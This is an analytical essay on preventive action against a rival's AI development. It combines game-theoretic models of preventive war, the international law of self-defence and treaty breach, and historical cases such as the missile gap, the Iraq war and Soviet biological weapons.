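The observer in the model learns nothing between the first warning and the forbidden act, but a real observer can watch for preparations. Let p be 30 per cent, d 0.8 and the cost of an early response 10. Acting at once then has an expected cost of 13, and waiting for the act has an expected cost of 14.4. Now suppose that 80 per cent of committed rivals and 10 per cent of bluffers would build the special facility. If the observer acts when the facility appears, and otherwise relies on the late response, the expected cost falls to 8.4.

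Waiting for the facility is still better than acting at once unless the delay cuts the early response's success rate from 90 per cent to below about 71 per cent. This is a good argument for using preparatory conduct as a trigger, but it is weaker when the preparation is ambiguous. For example, the expected cost is 11.2 for an ordinary data centre, which half of bluffers would also build.

More information can make war more likely. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler. While his aims were uncertain, Britain and France made larger and larger concessions. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, British leaders grew confident that they faced an adversary whose demands they would rather fight than meet.

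Waiting also has running costs, since a state may need to pay for spies and armed forces for as long as the rival remains a threat. Powell shows that war can become attractive if permanent deterrence costs more than trying to eliminate the threat.

### How early action can create the threat

Early action can provoke a rival that would otherwise have done nothing. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own protection make another less secure, and the other responds in kind. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) notes that this happens especially when states can't tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. A data centre for military AI, for example, could serve either purpose.

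Adding provocation to the cost model considerably raises the threshold for an early response. Suppose an early response drives one in ten otherwise harmless rivals into a secret project that causes the full loss of 100. If the early response costs 10 and d is 0.8, the threshold rises from 26 to 42 per cent, and the state would need considerably better evidence than a boast to justify acting early.

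In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. If being first is worth more than the perceived risks, both accelerate, and either would be worse off slowing down alone. If the risks seem greater, the countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one country develops AGI and that both share the same beliefs about the risks, so it can't describe a race in which only one government fears them.

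Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China and finds that both choose sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. This result depends on leaders seeing the contest as a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Root then adds repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry less stable.

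Repetition makes matters worse here, even though it often helps players cooperate by letting them punish a cheat later. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives one reason it can fail. Two gunslingers would both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and a dead victim can't retaliate. A state that feared permanent defeat by a rival's AI would have the same reason to discount future punishment.

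If a government habitually acted on rumours, it would distort later evidence, just as punishing boasts does, and a third party might plant false evidence to provoke an attack on its enemy. The government could not take silence as reassurance either. Fearon recounts that Russian leaders in 1904 were almost certain they could defeat Japan and refused to compromise, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had no good way to correct the Russians. They would have dismissed a boast, and explaining the war plan in detail might have ruined it.

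### Preventive war between states that understand each other

Fearon shows that preventive war can happen even when states can observe one another's motives and those motives won't change. The declining state, he writes, "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, so it may start a war even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. The usual account of the security dilemma, by contrast, attributes distrust between states to motives that are hidden or may change.

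Suppose two states share something worth 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a tenth of its value. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only 40 per cent next year. If it fights now, it can expect 54 a year, which is 60 per cent of the remaining 90. If it waits, the rising state could expect 54 from a war next year and will demand at least that much, leaving no more than 46. The rising state would promise 55 a year for ever to avoid a war now, since it can expect only 36 from one. But both know that it would demand more once it was stronger, so the declining state can't rely on the promise and, if it is patient, attacks.

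In Fearon's formal version, the rising state's chance of winning goes from q₁ to q₂. The declining state attacks if

δq₂ − q₁ > C(1 − δ)²,

where C is its cost of war and δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much it values the next period compared with the present one. For very patient states the right-hand side is close to zero, so almost any rise in the rival's power leads to war. This happens because the model counts the cost of war once but the loss of power in every later period.

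Powell has war destroy a fixed share, w, of everything in dispute, which gives a less extreme result. If the rival's chance of winning rises by Δ in one period, patient states fight when

Δ(1 − w) > w.

With w at 10 per cent, the shift must exceed about 11 percentage points to cause war. This threshold applies to the change between one round of bargaining and the next, so a shift of 20 points causes war if it happens in a year but not if it is spread evenly over ten. Powell finds the same pattern in pre-emptive war. When striking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power.

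Fearon thinks preventive motives are more common than pre-emptive ones, and quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor as saying that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing strength, but many hoped Russia would give way over Serbia, so this fear probably made them more willing to risk war without being its only cause. Russia could have promised not to exploit its future strength in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Patell and Guest later called this difficulty the power shift problem.

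A sincere declaration of peaceful intent does not prevent this kind of war, because the declining state already believes it. Fearon suggests that the rising state could instead give up some of the sources of its new power. Great powers once did something similar by letting rivals make compensating gains when one of them acquired territory. A country leading in AI might share chips or models, though it would be hard to tell how much it had to share.

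*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. Much of that risk would be of preventive war in the sense used here. Under Powell's formula, a state that expected its chance of winning a war to fall from 50 per cent to zero would fight unless war destroyed more than a third of what was at stake.

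That calculation assumes the state is certain about what AI will do. If the state saw only a 12.5 per cent chance of such a collapse, the expected shift would be about 6 points, and it would stay at peace if war destroyed more than about 6 per cent. A large nuclear war would destroy far more than either figure, so the theory gives little reason to expect open war between nuclear powers whose leaders think it would become nuclear. Sabotage destroys much less and might tempt a state facing a smaller shift, but it may only delay the rival instead of settling the dispute.

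### Suspected weapons programmes

Most large, rapid shifts in power result from a decision to arm, according to Debs and Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014). Economic growth alone seldom produces them. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, gives the example of Japan and West Germany, which grew quickly relative to the United States in the 1980s but chose not to build powerful militaries or acquire nuclear weapons. A threatened state can therefore try to deter the decision itself.

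In Debs and Monteiro's model, peace prevails if a rival's investment in weapons is perfectly visible, because the rival knows that arming would bring an attack. If the rival can arm in secret, it may hope to finish the weapon before the state watching it can respond. Secret arming would look safe if that state never struck without proof, but if it struck at every suspicion, no rival would arm and every strike would be a mistake. States may therefore sometimes attack without conclusive evidence, and some of those attacks will hit programmes that don't exist.

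Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, add the progress of a weapons programme over time. The observing state sees this progress imperfectly and waits until the weapon seems imminent, rather than attacking at the first sign of a programme. Bas and Coe show in the appendix that war no longer occurs in the model once the rival has the weapon, so waiting too long removes the option of preventive attack. An observer that underestimates progress may be surprised by a finished weapon, while one that overestimates it may fight a mistaken war.

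Bas and Coe find that the historical evidence fits this account. They find that the progress of nuclear programmes and intelligence estimates of that progress explain most of the confrontations they examined. Waiting until the last moment would be more dangerous with AI if observers couldn't recognise that moment. A nuclear programme has to produce a known amount of fissile material, while an AI developer may not know in advance which training run will give it a decisive capability.

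Bas and Coe find that better monitoring can encourage proliferation, as can measures that delay a programme. This is probably because an observer with good intelligence can let a programme run longer before attacking, which makes starting one less risky. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* concludes that governments should assess such measures separately for each potential proliferator, since a policy that discourages one may encourage another.

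Inspection doesn't always protect a programme from attack either. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, by Fuhrmann, covers more than ten military strikes on nuclear programmes. Many of the targets were officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards, but their attackers evidently weren't willing to rely on the agency to warn them in time.

Negotiated deals raise a similar timing problem. In related work, Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to reach a nonproliferation deal when a weapons programme is rudimentary or seems close to success. Sanctions enforce an early deal, while the threat of immediate conflict enforces a late one. But a late deal must offer more to the state building the weapon, so a state that expects one will refuse the early offer and keep building. Similarly, a rival offered access to advanced chips in return for limits on its AI research could refuse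 if it expected a better offer once its project was nearly finished.

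## What does international law allow before a breach or an attack?

International law may forbid an early response even when a state considers it worthwhile. One set of rules governs the use of force, and another governs when a party to a treaty may stop complying with it. Many milder responses break no obligation. A government can cut aid, expel diplomats or refuse to sell chips in response to a speech alone, unless a trade agreement or other treaty says otherwise. Lawyers call such lawful but unfriendly acts retorsion.

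### When a state may strike first

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids member states to threaten or use force against one another. The United Nations High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change (2004) identified two exceptions, self-defence and military action that the Security Council authorises. Article 51 of the Charter preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that uses this right must immediately report its actions to the Council, so it could not keep its sabotage of a data centre secret without breaking this rule.

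Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the "inherent" right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about whether "if" means "only if". According to *Scope of Legitimate Self-Defense*, most governments and scholars think it does. Customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of states' practice, had allowed force against a threatened attack, and Derek Bowett and Stephen Schwebel argued that the word "inherent" preserved that older right.

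Lawyers usually trace the older right of self-defence to the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that supplied Canadian rebels on Navy Island in the Niagara River. In December 1837 a force from Canada crossed to the American side, set the ship on fire and sent it towards the falls. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Taken literally, this standard rules out almost any planned strike.

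The raid may have failed Webster's test. *The Merits of the Case*, a chapter of Craig Forcese's book on the affair, cites a historian who thought it did and describes how contemporaries disagreed about the raid, often along national lines. Robert Phillimore, an English lawyer who defended the raid in 1842, stressed that the rebels had been firing across the frontier day and night, so the most famous precedent for striking first concerned a fight already under way.

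The High-level Panel accepted that a state may use force before it is attacked if the attack is imminent, no other means would deflect it and the force is proportionate. It refused to extend this right to threats that are real but not imminent, such as a state acquiring the capability to make nuclear weapons, allegedly with hostile intent. The panel said that a government with good evidence of such a danger should take it to the Security Council, which can authorise force even if the threat is not imminent. Before agreeing, the Council should consider whether other measures could work and whether force would do more harm than inaction. If the Council refuses, the panel reasoned, there is by definition still time for persuasion, deterrence and containment.

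That last step is doubtful, because an attack may be years away when the last good chance to prevent it is only days away, for instance if the rival is about to move its chips underground. The Security Council is also badly placed to judge an AI dispute between the United States and China, since either country can veto a resolution against itself.

A commentary from the Hoover Institution objects that governments care more about how grave and probable a threat is than about whether it is imminent. In the previous section's cost model, too, timing matters only because it affects the chance that a later response would succeed. The panel worried about what would happen if every state reasoned this way. Each would use its own estimates of probability and loss, and if one state had the right to strike preventively, every state would have it. This seems to me a strong argument for keeping the imminence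 test in the law, even though it will sometimes give the wrong answer.

In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former principal legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a looser test of imminence in sixteen principles on self-defence against non-state groups. Under them, a government would weigh how soon and how probable an attack was, whether it was part of a continuing pattern, how much harm it would do, and whether there would be a later chance to stop it with less harm to bystanders. The government would not need to know where the attack would happen, as long as it had a reasonable and objective basis for expecting one.

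Rona and Wala (2013), of the campaign group Human Rights First, rejected Bethlehem's principles as a radical rewrite of the law on going to war. Critics also objected that the principles substituted the legal opinions of powerful states for the practice of all states. Bethlehem was writing about armed groups, many of which had attacked before and would probably do so again. An AI research programme has no such record of violence, which weakens the case for applying the factor that would be most tempting for AI, the last chance to act.

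### What a declared intention adds

On any of these readings, a declared intention cannot make an attack imminent if the speaker lacks the means to carry it out. If the speaker has the means, the declaration can help show what they are for. If troops gather near a border at the time of their annual exercise, the neighbouring state has little ground for striking them. If their government has also announced that it will invade on Monday, an attack looks much more imminent.

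The panel wanted credible evidence of both capability and "specific intent", even for preventive force that the Council authorises. A general ambition to lead the world in AI is not specific in this sense. The Stanley Center adds that a state that strikes pre-emptively bears the burden of proving that the threat was real and imminent. A public speech can help meet that burden because other governments can read it, whereas they usually can't read secret intelligence.

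A statement can also be unlawful in itself. In a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, held that declaring a readiness to use force is an illegal threat if using that force would be illegal. A government that says it will build superintelligence has not threatened force, but a rival that promises to bomb the data centre has probably made an illegal threat, unless it could lawfully carry it out. The target of an unlawful threat still can't treat it as an armed attack.

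### Why AI development fits these tests poorly

The law of self-defence assumes that somebody is going to attack, but a training run does not show whether or when that will happen. If a rival fears that the builder will lose control of the system and the system itself will do the damage, the builder's intentions are little guide to the danger. The builder may sincerely want new medicines and be harmed as badly as everyone else. If the rival fears domination, the harm may come as economic pressure, which is not an armed attack under Article 51.

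One draft AI treaty invokes self-defence, and some writers on deterrence describe a bid for AI dominance as an act of war, but neither claim reflects settled law. The case for force would be much easier to make if a state were about to use a finished AI system to disable its neighbour's power grid and air defences, because the neighbour would be responding to an imminent attack. It would matter little that the weapon was AI.

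### When a treaty partner may stop performing

A state that suspected another of violating a treaty limiting AI might ask whether it still had to comply. Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets one party to a bilateral treaty terminate or suspend it if the other commits a "material breach". That means violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, or rejecting the treaty in a way the Convention does not allow.

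A government that announces that a treaty no longer binds it may therefore commit a material breach by the announcement itself, before it has exceeded any limit. But a government that gives notice of withdrawal under the treaty's own terms has not repudiated the treaty, and one that says it would like a higher limit may only be asking to renegotiate. The hardest case is a government that announces it will exceed the limit next March but insists that it respects the treaty.

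When a treaty has many parties, a state specially affected by a breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the state in breach. The other parties may unanimously suspend or end the treaty altogether. Any party other than the state in breach may also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. This last rule suits arms control, where one state's cheating can make restraint dangerous for all the others. Article 60 also lets parties write their own rules about breach into the treaty.

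A state that wants to keep the treaty in force may prefer a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state uses to press a wrongdoer to comply again. For example, it might withhold technical data that it owes the wrongdoer under another agreement. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the main rules on this subject, distinguishes countermeasures from termination under Article 60 and leaves the use of force to other rules. Chatham House notes that lawyers generally regard the right to take countermeasures as customary law, although some developing countries thought it outdated and likely to favour powerful states.

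A state may take countermeasures only after another state has committed a wrongful act, so a mere plan is not enough. It also cannot easily rely on the idea from contract law that a party may withhold performance while its partner is in breach. Greece tried a defence of this kind after objecting to its northern neighbour's admission to NATO. Bruno Simma replied in *Separate opinion of Judge Simma* that Article 60 is the only basis in treaty law for suspending performance because of an earlier breach.

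### Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros, step by step

The International Court of Justice had to apply nearly all of these rules in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), a dispute about dams. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a joint system on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo in what is now Slovakia and at Nagymaros in Hungary. The court found that both states had broken their obligations.

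| Date | What happened | What the Court decided |
|---|---|---|
| From May 1989 | Hungary suspended and then abandoned its works | Unlawful |
| November 1991 | Czechoslovakia began building a substitute, "Variant C", on its own territory | Lawful preparation |
| 19 May 1992 | Hungary gave notice that it would terminate the treaty six days later | Premature and without legal effect |
| October 1992 | Czechoslovakia dammed the river and diverted most of its water | Unlawful |

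Hungary pleaded necessity because it feared for the region's wildlife and Budapest's drinking water. Necessity can excuse a state for breaking an obligation if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The International Court of Justice accepted that the environment was an essential interest, but held that mere fear of a possible peril was not enough. A committee of Hungary's own Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that reliable forecasts would require at least five years of monitoring after construction. Hungary also had other remedies, such as adding gravel to the riverbed to counter erosion or treating river water for Budapest.

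The judges added that a distant peril can be imminent if its arrival is already certain and inevitable. A state that applied this reasoning to superintelligence would have trouble proving that catastrophe was certain, because experts disagree widely about AI and the state that pleads necessity is not the sole judge of whether necessity exists. The plea might excuse breaking a trade agreement, but would hardly excuse an airstrike on a data centre, because it cannot excuse breaching a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart. Lawyers widely regard the ban on aggression as such a norm.

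Czechoslovakia warned Hungary in October 1989 that it would start a substitute project if the works did not resume. In April 1992 its prime minister wrote that the two states still had time to reach agreement before the river was dammed, which he expected by 31 October. The Court held that Czechoslovakia committed a breach only when it diverted the water. It found the earlier preparation of Variant C on Czechoslovak territory lawful because Czechoslovakia could still have abandoned the works and they did not predetermine its final decision.

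Slovakia, which inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia split, argued that the diversion was at least a lawful countermeasure. Hungary had acted wrongfully first, and Czechoslovakia had repeatedly asked it to resume work. But the diversion took 80 to 90 per cent of a shared river's water, and the Court found this out of proportion to the injury Czechoslovakia had suffered.

Hungary correctly predicted the diversion five months ahead, but its termination failed because Czechoslovakia had not yet breached the treaty. The Court also held two other things against Hungary: it had given only six days' notice, and its own earlier breach had led to the diversion. The Court rejected Hungary's argument that the treaty could not survive repudiation by both sides, and told the two states to negotiate.

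Czechoslovakia could have terminated the treaty after Hungary abandoned the works, but the Court observed that this would have brought the dams no closer to completion. A state worried that a rival was planning a large training run would have an even stronger reason not to terminate a treaty banning such runs, because termination would free the rival to proceed.

If an AI treaty banned only training runs above a certain size, then under the reasoning in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* a party could build the data centre, fill it with chips and publish a starting date without breaching the treaty, provided that it could still cancel the run and did not reject the treaty itself. Waiting for a breach was tolerable in that dispute over the Danube because money could compensate Hungary for much of its loss, but it would be far less tolerable if the finished AI system gave the party that built it a permanent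 advantage. Drafters can address this by making some of the preparation unlawful, for example through a declaration duty, which requires parties to report their plans in advance. Starting construction on an unreported data centre would then breach the treaty.

### Repudiation in contract law

National courts have been more willing to act on words. In *Hochster v De la Tour* (1853), a traveller had hired a courier for a three-month tour of Europe starting on 1 June 1852. On 11 May he told the courier that he no longer wanted him. The courier sued on 22 May, and the traveller objected that nobody could break a contract before performance was due. The English court allowed the claim because the courier would otherwise have had to keep himself free for a journey he knew would not happen, instead of looking for other work.

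The Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Anticipatory Breach* describes two forms of anticipatory breach in English law. A party can clearly and finally refuse to perform, or can make itself unable to perform, as when someone sells a promised painting to another buyer. If the threatened breach is serious enough, the other party may terminate the contract and claim damages at once. Ze, in *Anticipatory breach of contract*, thinks the doctrine became established because it is certain and convenient, even though this made the legal reasoning less coherent. China nevertheless adopted a version in its contract law.

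Trans-Lex's *Anticipatory breach* (2020), a statement of principles for international commerce, requires a party's intention not to perform to be absolute and unequivocal, unless it is otherwise clear that a fundamental failure is coming. In American law, as The Business Professor explains, someone who repudiates a contract can usually withdraw the repudiation before performance is due, unless the other party has already cancelled or materially changed its position. A similar rule between states would let a leader retreat from a rash announcement.

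Repudiation under Article 60 is the closest equivalent in treaty law, and a state can also repudiate a treaty through its conduct. The ICJ interpreted Hungary's abandonment of the works as expressing unwillingness to comply. But the law on state responsibility gives less protection against threats. Nolan and Sourgens, in *What is a Distressed Investor to Do?*, consider foreign investors whose property a government threatens to seize. An investor might sensibly sell early to limit its losses, but incomplete acts alone do not make the state responsible.

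### Demanding assurance

In most disputes, the worried party has grounds for doubt but no clear refusal. In American sales law, section 2-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a party with reasonable grounds for insecurity demand adequate assurance of performance in writing. A factory that hears its steel supplier is close to bankruptcy might ask for a bank guarantee. The worried party may suspend its own performance while it waits, if that is commercially reasonable. If the other party doesn't provide the assurance within a reasonable time, which cannot exceed 30 days, the failure counts as repudiation. *Suspension or Avoidance against Anticipatory Breach* describes the same concern in international sales, where a serious possibility of non-performance can call for legal protection even without a repudiation.

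Questioning a government first is an attractive middle course between acting on its statements and waiting for it to act. A boast or a rumour justifies a question, and only a bad answer justifies a stronger response. Like a costly signal, the answer can separate honest parties from cheats, but only if the government must do more than repeat its promise.

International law gives states no general right to demand assurance before a breach. A state may owe assurances that it will not repeat a breach, but only after it has committed one. Hungary came close to demanding assurance when it asked Czechoslovakia to stop work on Variant C while experts studied the likely effects. Czechoslovakia refused, and the Court did not treat the refusal as a breach. The Court also observed that Hungary had helped make fruitful negotiations difficult by suspending its own works.

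States must act in good faith, and Article 65 of the Vienna Convention requires a party that wants to terminate a treaty to notify the others first and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object. This procedure delays a state that suspects another party, but it doesn't require that party to prove anything.

Treaty partners can create a right to assurance. An AI agreement might let a party state its grounds, demand access to a named data centre within 30 days, and treat refusal as a material breach. But in the earlier example of a 100-day training run, the response took effect on day 75, so a 30-day wait for assurance would delay it until day 105, after the run had finished. To avoid this, the parties would need a shorter deadline, a duty to pause training until the demand was met, or a right to demand assurance while the data centre was still under construction.

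The parties would also need a judge to decide whether a demand for assurance was reasonable. In commercial disputes, a court can hold a company liable if it demands assurance without good reason and then stops paying. Between states, a government looking for a pretext could reject every assurance, and an innocent government might refuse inspectors because it had unrelated military secrets in the building. A sensible clause would therefore attach limited consequences to refusal, such as suspending chip deliveries owed under the agreement. Refusing an inspection is not an armed attack, so even if it were a material breach, it would not give the other parties a right to bomb the data centre.

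## What happened when states acted on words, and when they waited for deeds?

Governments have often ignored the legal distinction between a plan and a breach. They have gone to war over weapons that did not exist, and have watched rivals break treaties for years before doing much about it. The United States acted on a boast in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s and on a presumed aim when it invaded Iraq in 2003. Governments waited for deeds in the cases of Soviet biological weapons, a Russian cruise missile and North Korea's bomb. Iran is a mixed case, because Israel and the United States attacked large, visible preparations without public proof that Iran had decided to build a weapon.

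### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead between continents. In *Soviet Propaganda Treatment of the USSR's Strategic Rocket Capability* (1959), analysts at the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, the US office that monitored foreign radio and newspapers, tracked how Nikita Khrushchev's claims grew. In November 1957 he spoke of producing ICBMs. A year later he said that the country had successfully set up production. He said in January 1959 that it had organised "serial" production, and in February that it had mastered serial production. Meanwhile, Soviet translators began translating the Russian word for "serial" as "volume", which sounded like more missiles.

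The CIA's analysts believed the claims. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), reports that they told the White House in early 1959 that mass production had begun, and accepted this as fact again that June.

The analysts could see much less than Khrushchev described. A panel of outside experts had expected 30 to 40 test flights by July 1959, but only 25 had taken place when it met in August. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch locations and confirmed only one, the test range itself. One CIA analyst estimated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had found them. Air Force intelligence officers replied that the United States was missing the evidence, and spy planes had indeed never photographed large parts of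 the Soviet Union.

The table shows the forecasts that the intelligence agencies approved in February 1960, with the number of launchers that analysts later established.

| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Main forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

Khrushchev's boasts contributed to these errors, but so did Soviet conduct. The strongest evidence behind the forecasts was that Soviet engineers kept testing their first ICBM, and analysts reasonably assumed that a state deploys what it tests. But the missile was huge and its fuel could not stay in the tank for long, so Soviet leaders had decided to field very few and wait for a better design.

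Many forecasts also didn't address the question politicians were asking. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* explains that they showed how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, which the public took as the number it would build. When Defence Secretary Thomas Gates introduced a lower forecast in January 1960, based on what the Soviet Union would probably build, senators who had been warning of a gap demanded to know why the measure had changed. They had some reason to be suspicious, because an estimate of a rival's intentions is easier to skew than a count of its factories, but even the lower forecast was far too high.

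Politicians responded before the evidence improved. John Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles, and in March 1961 he asked Congress for money to speed up the Polaris submarine and Minuteman missile programmes. By then satellites had begun to photograph the Soviet Union. That spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who spied for Britain and the United States, reported that the missile gap was a hoax, though he warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles.

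*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, a US intelligence estimate dated 21 September 1961, lowered the estimated Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. A fuller text from the State Department's Office of the Historian includes a dissent by the head of Air Force intelligence, who thought there had been about 50 in the middle of the year. One of his reasons was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". If the foreign policy was part of the bluff, as it seems to have been, this reasoning was circular. Khrushchev's son later recalled his father explaining that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

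The United States had been ahead all along, but its build-up continued after the supposed missile gap was disproved. The build-up had other causes too, so nobody can say how many missiles the United States would have built without the false alarm. Later in the 1960s, American analysts underestimated Soviet forces instead. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, this was because they failed to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match American deployments. The American build-up, which was partly a response to a Soviet lead that didn't exist, may therefore have contributed to the Soviet build-up.

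### Iraq in 2003

Iraq's government said before the war that it had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The American and British governments did not believe it, and the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL describes the threat from such weapons as their main stated reason for invading. They had grounds for suspicion, because Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and Iraq had deceived United Nations inspectors in the 1990s. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush argued that the United States had to look hard at every place where terrorists might get weapons of mass destruction, and that Iraq's regime stood out.

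Inspectors found little to support the claim. Iraq readmitted them before the war, and they had found no stockpiles when they left in March 2003, a few days before the invasion. Charles Duelfer, who later led the American search, had expected to find more than he did, but he told senators that Iraq's decision to let the inspectors in was a "key indicator" that it had no large stockpile (PBS NewsHour, 2004).

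American investigators then had free access to Iraq's buildings, papers and officials, which observers of a rival almost never get. David Kay, who first led the search, said the prewar assessments had been "almost all wrong". Duelfer reported in autumn 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 Gulf War (Arms Control Association, *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*, 2004). He could not say definitively whether anyone had moved materials out of Iraq before the war, according to The Washington Times (2004).

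The findings on Saddam's intentions were closer to what Washington had believed. *Regime Strategic Intent*, the section of Duelfer's report on them, concludes that Saddam wanted to end sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons once sanctions were gone. Penketh quotes Duelfer as calling the evidence for this "fragmentary and circumstantial". Investigators found no written plan to revive the weapons and no group of officials working on one. They relied on Saddam's lieutenants, who said they had understood his wishes from long association and occasional remarks. emptywheel's *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness, Saddam Hussein* (2009), a blog post critical of the report, argues that this is why Duelfer was so keen to get an admission from Saddam himself.

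Bush was probably right that Saddam wanted weapons of mass destruction, but wrong that he had them. Supporters of the war could argue that Saddam's aim was enough to justify it, because he was working to end sanctions and might have succeeded. The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD* describes these efforts, but also quotes Jim Walsh, a security specialist at Harvard, who thought that inspections had worked as well as anyone could have wanted. Saddam had destroyed his stocks because he feared that inspectors would find them.

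Walsh's argument seems the better one for March 2003. If Saddam intended to wait until sanctions ended, the end of sanctions was the event to watch for, and it had not happened. Inspectors were in the country and would have had a fair chance of noticing new production. Under the earlier cost model, that is a case for waiting, even for a government almost sure of Saddam's intentions.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

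The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and Soviet leaders said they complied. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, writes in *Biohazard* that its great expansion began the year Moscow endorsed the ban. The programme spread over more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan and involved the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health.

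Western governments had one major warning in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 64 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but outsiders could not inspect the site, and the convention had no inspection system that might have compelled access. Much of the research took place inside Biopreparat, a network of laboratories that posed as a commercial organisation. Its equipment could make vaccines as well as weapons, so even a good photograph of the buildings would have been weak evidence of a weapons programme.

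The strong response came only in 1989, after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain. The Federation of American Scientists says he revealed an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. According to Pasechnik's obituary in The Guardian (2001), his account led President George H. W. Bush and the British prime ministers Margaret Thatcher and John Major to challenge Mikhail Gorbachev. Alibek defected in 1992 and supplied much more detail.

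In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme and ordered its end. He also admitted that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had come from a military laboratory, the Jamestown Foundation notes. *Soviet biological weapons program*, an encyclopaedia article, quotes later historians who judged that officials did not obey his order. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the fullest history of the programme, could not establish what had happened at three military facilities since 1992. They thought Russia might still have parts of an offensive programme, or that the truth might be better than people feared. Russia denies having an offensive programme, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

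The West missed most of a huge violation for about fourteen years after ratification. The Soviet Union never used the weapons in a war, but it might have done so in a crisis in the 1980s, so missing the violation was more dangerous than it looks in hindsight.

Soviet leaders may have made the reverse mistake at the same time. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's finding that an American disinformation campaign may have strengthened Moscow's belief that the United States had never ended its own programme. The United States had in fact renounced biological weapons in 1969. If the historians are right, Soviet scientists had an extra reason to go on breaking the treaty because they thought the Americans were doing the same, while Soviet assurances kept Western governments from finding out.

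### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 barred the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Russia always said that it complied, but it had also made its dislike of the treaty fairly plain. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* describes a compliance report in which American officials later cited Russia's earlier "anti-INF [Treaty] overtures" as important context for the violation.

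American intelligence observed test flights of a new Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, from the late 2000s. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* describes how Russia disguised them. The INF Treaty let a party test a missile over a forbidden distance from a fixed launcher on land if it intended to deploy the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia first tested the 9M729 over long distances from a fixed launcher, then over distances of less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Either kind of test could have had a lawful explanation on its own, but together they showed that Russia had a missile of forbidden range that it could launch from a ground vehicle.

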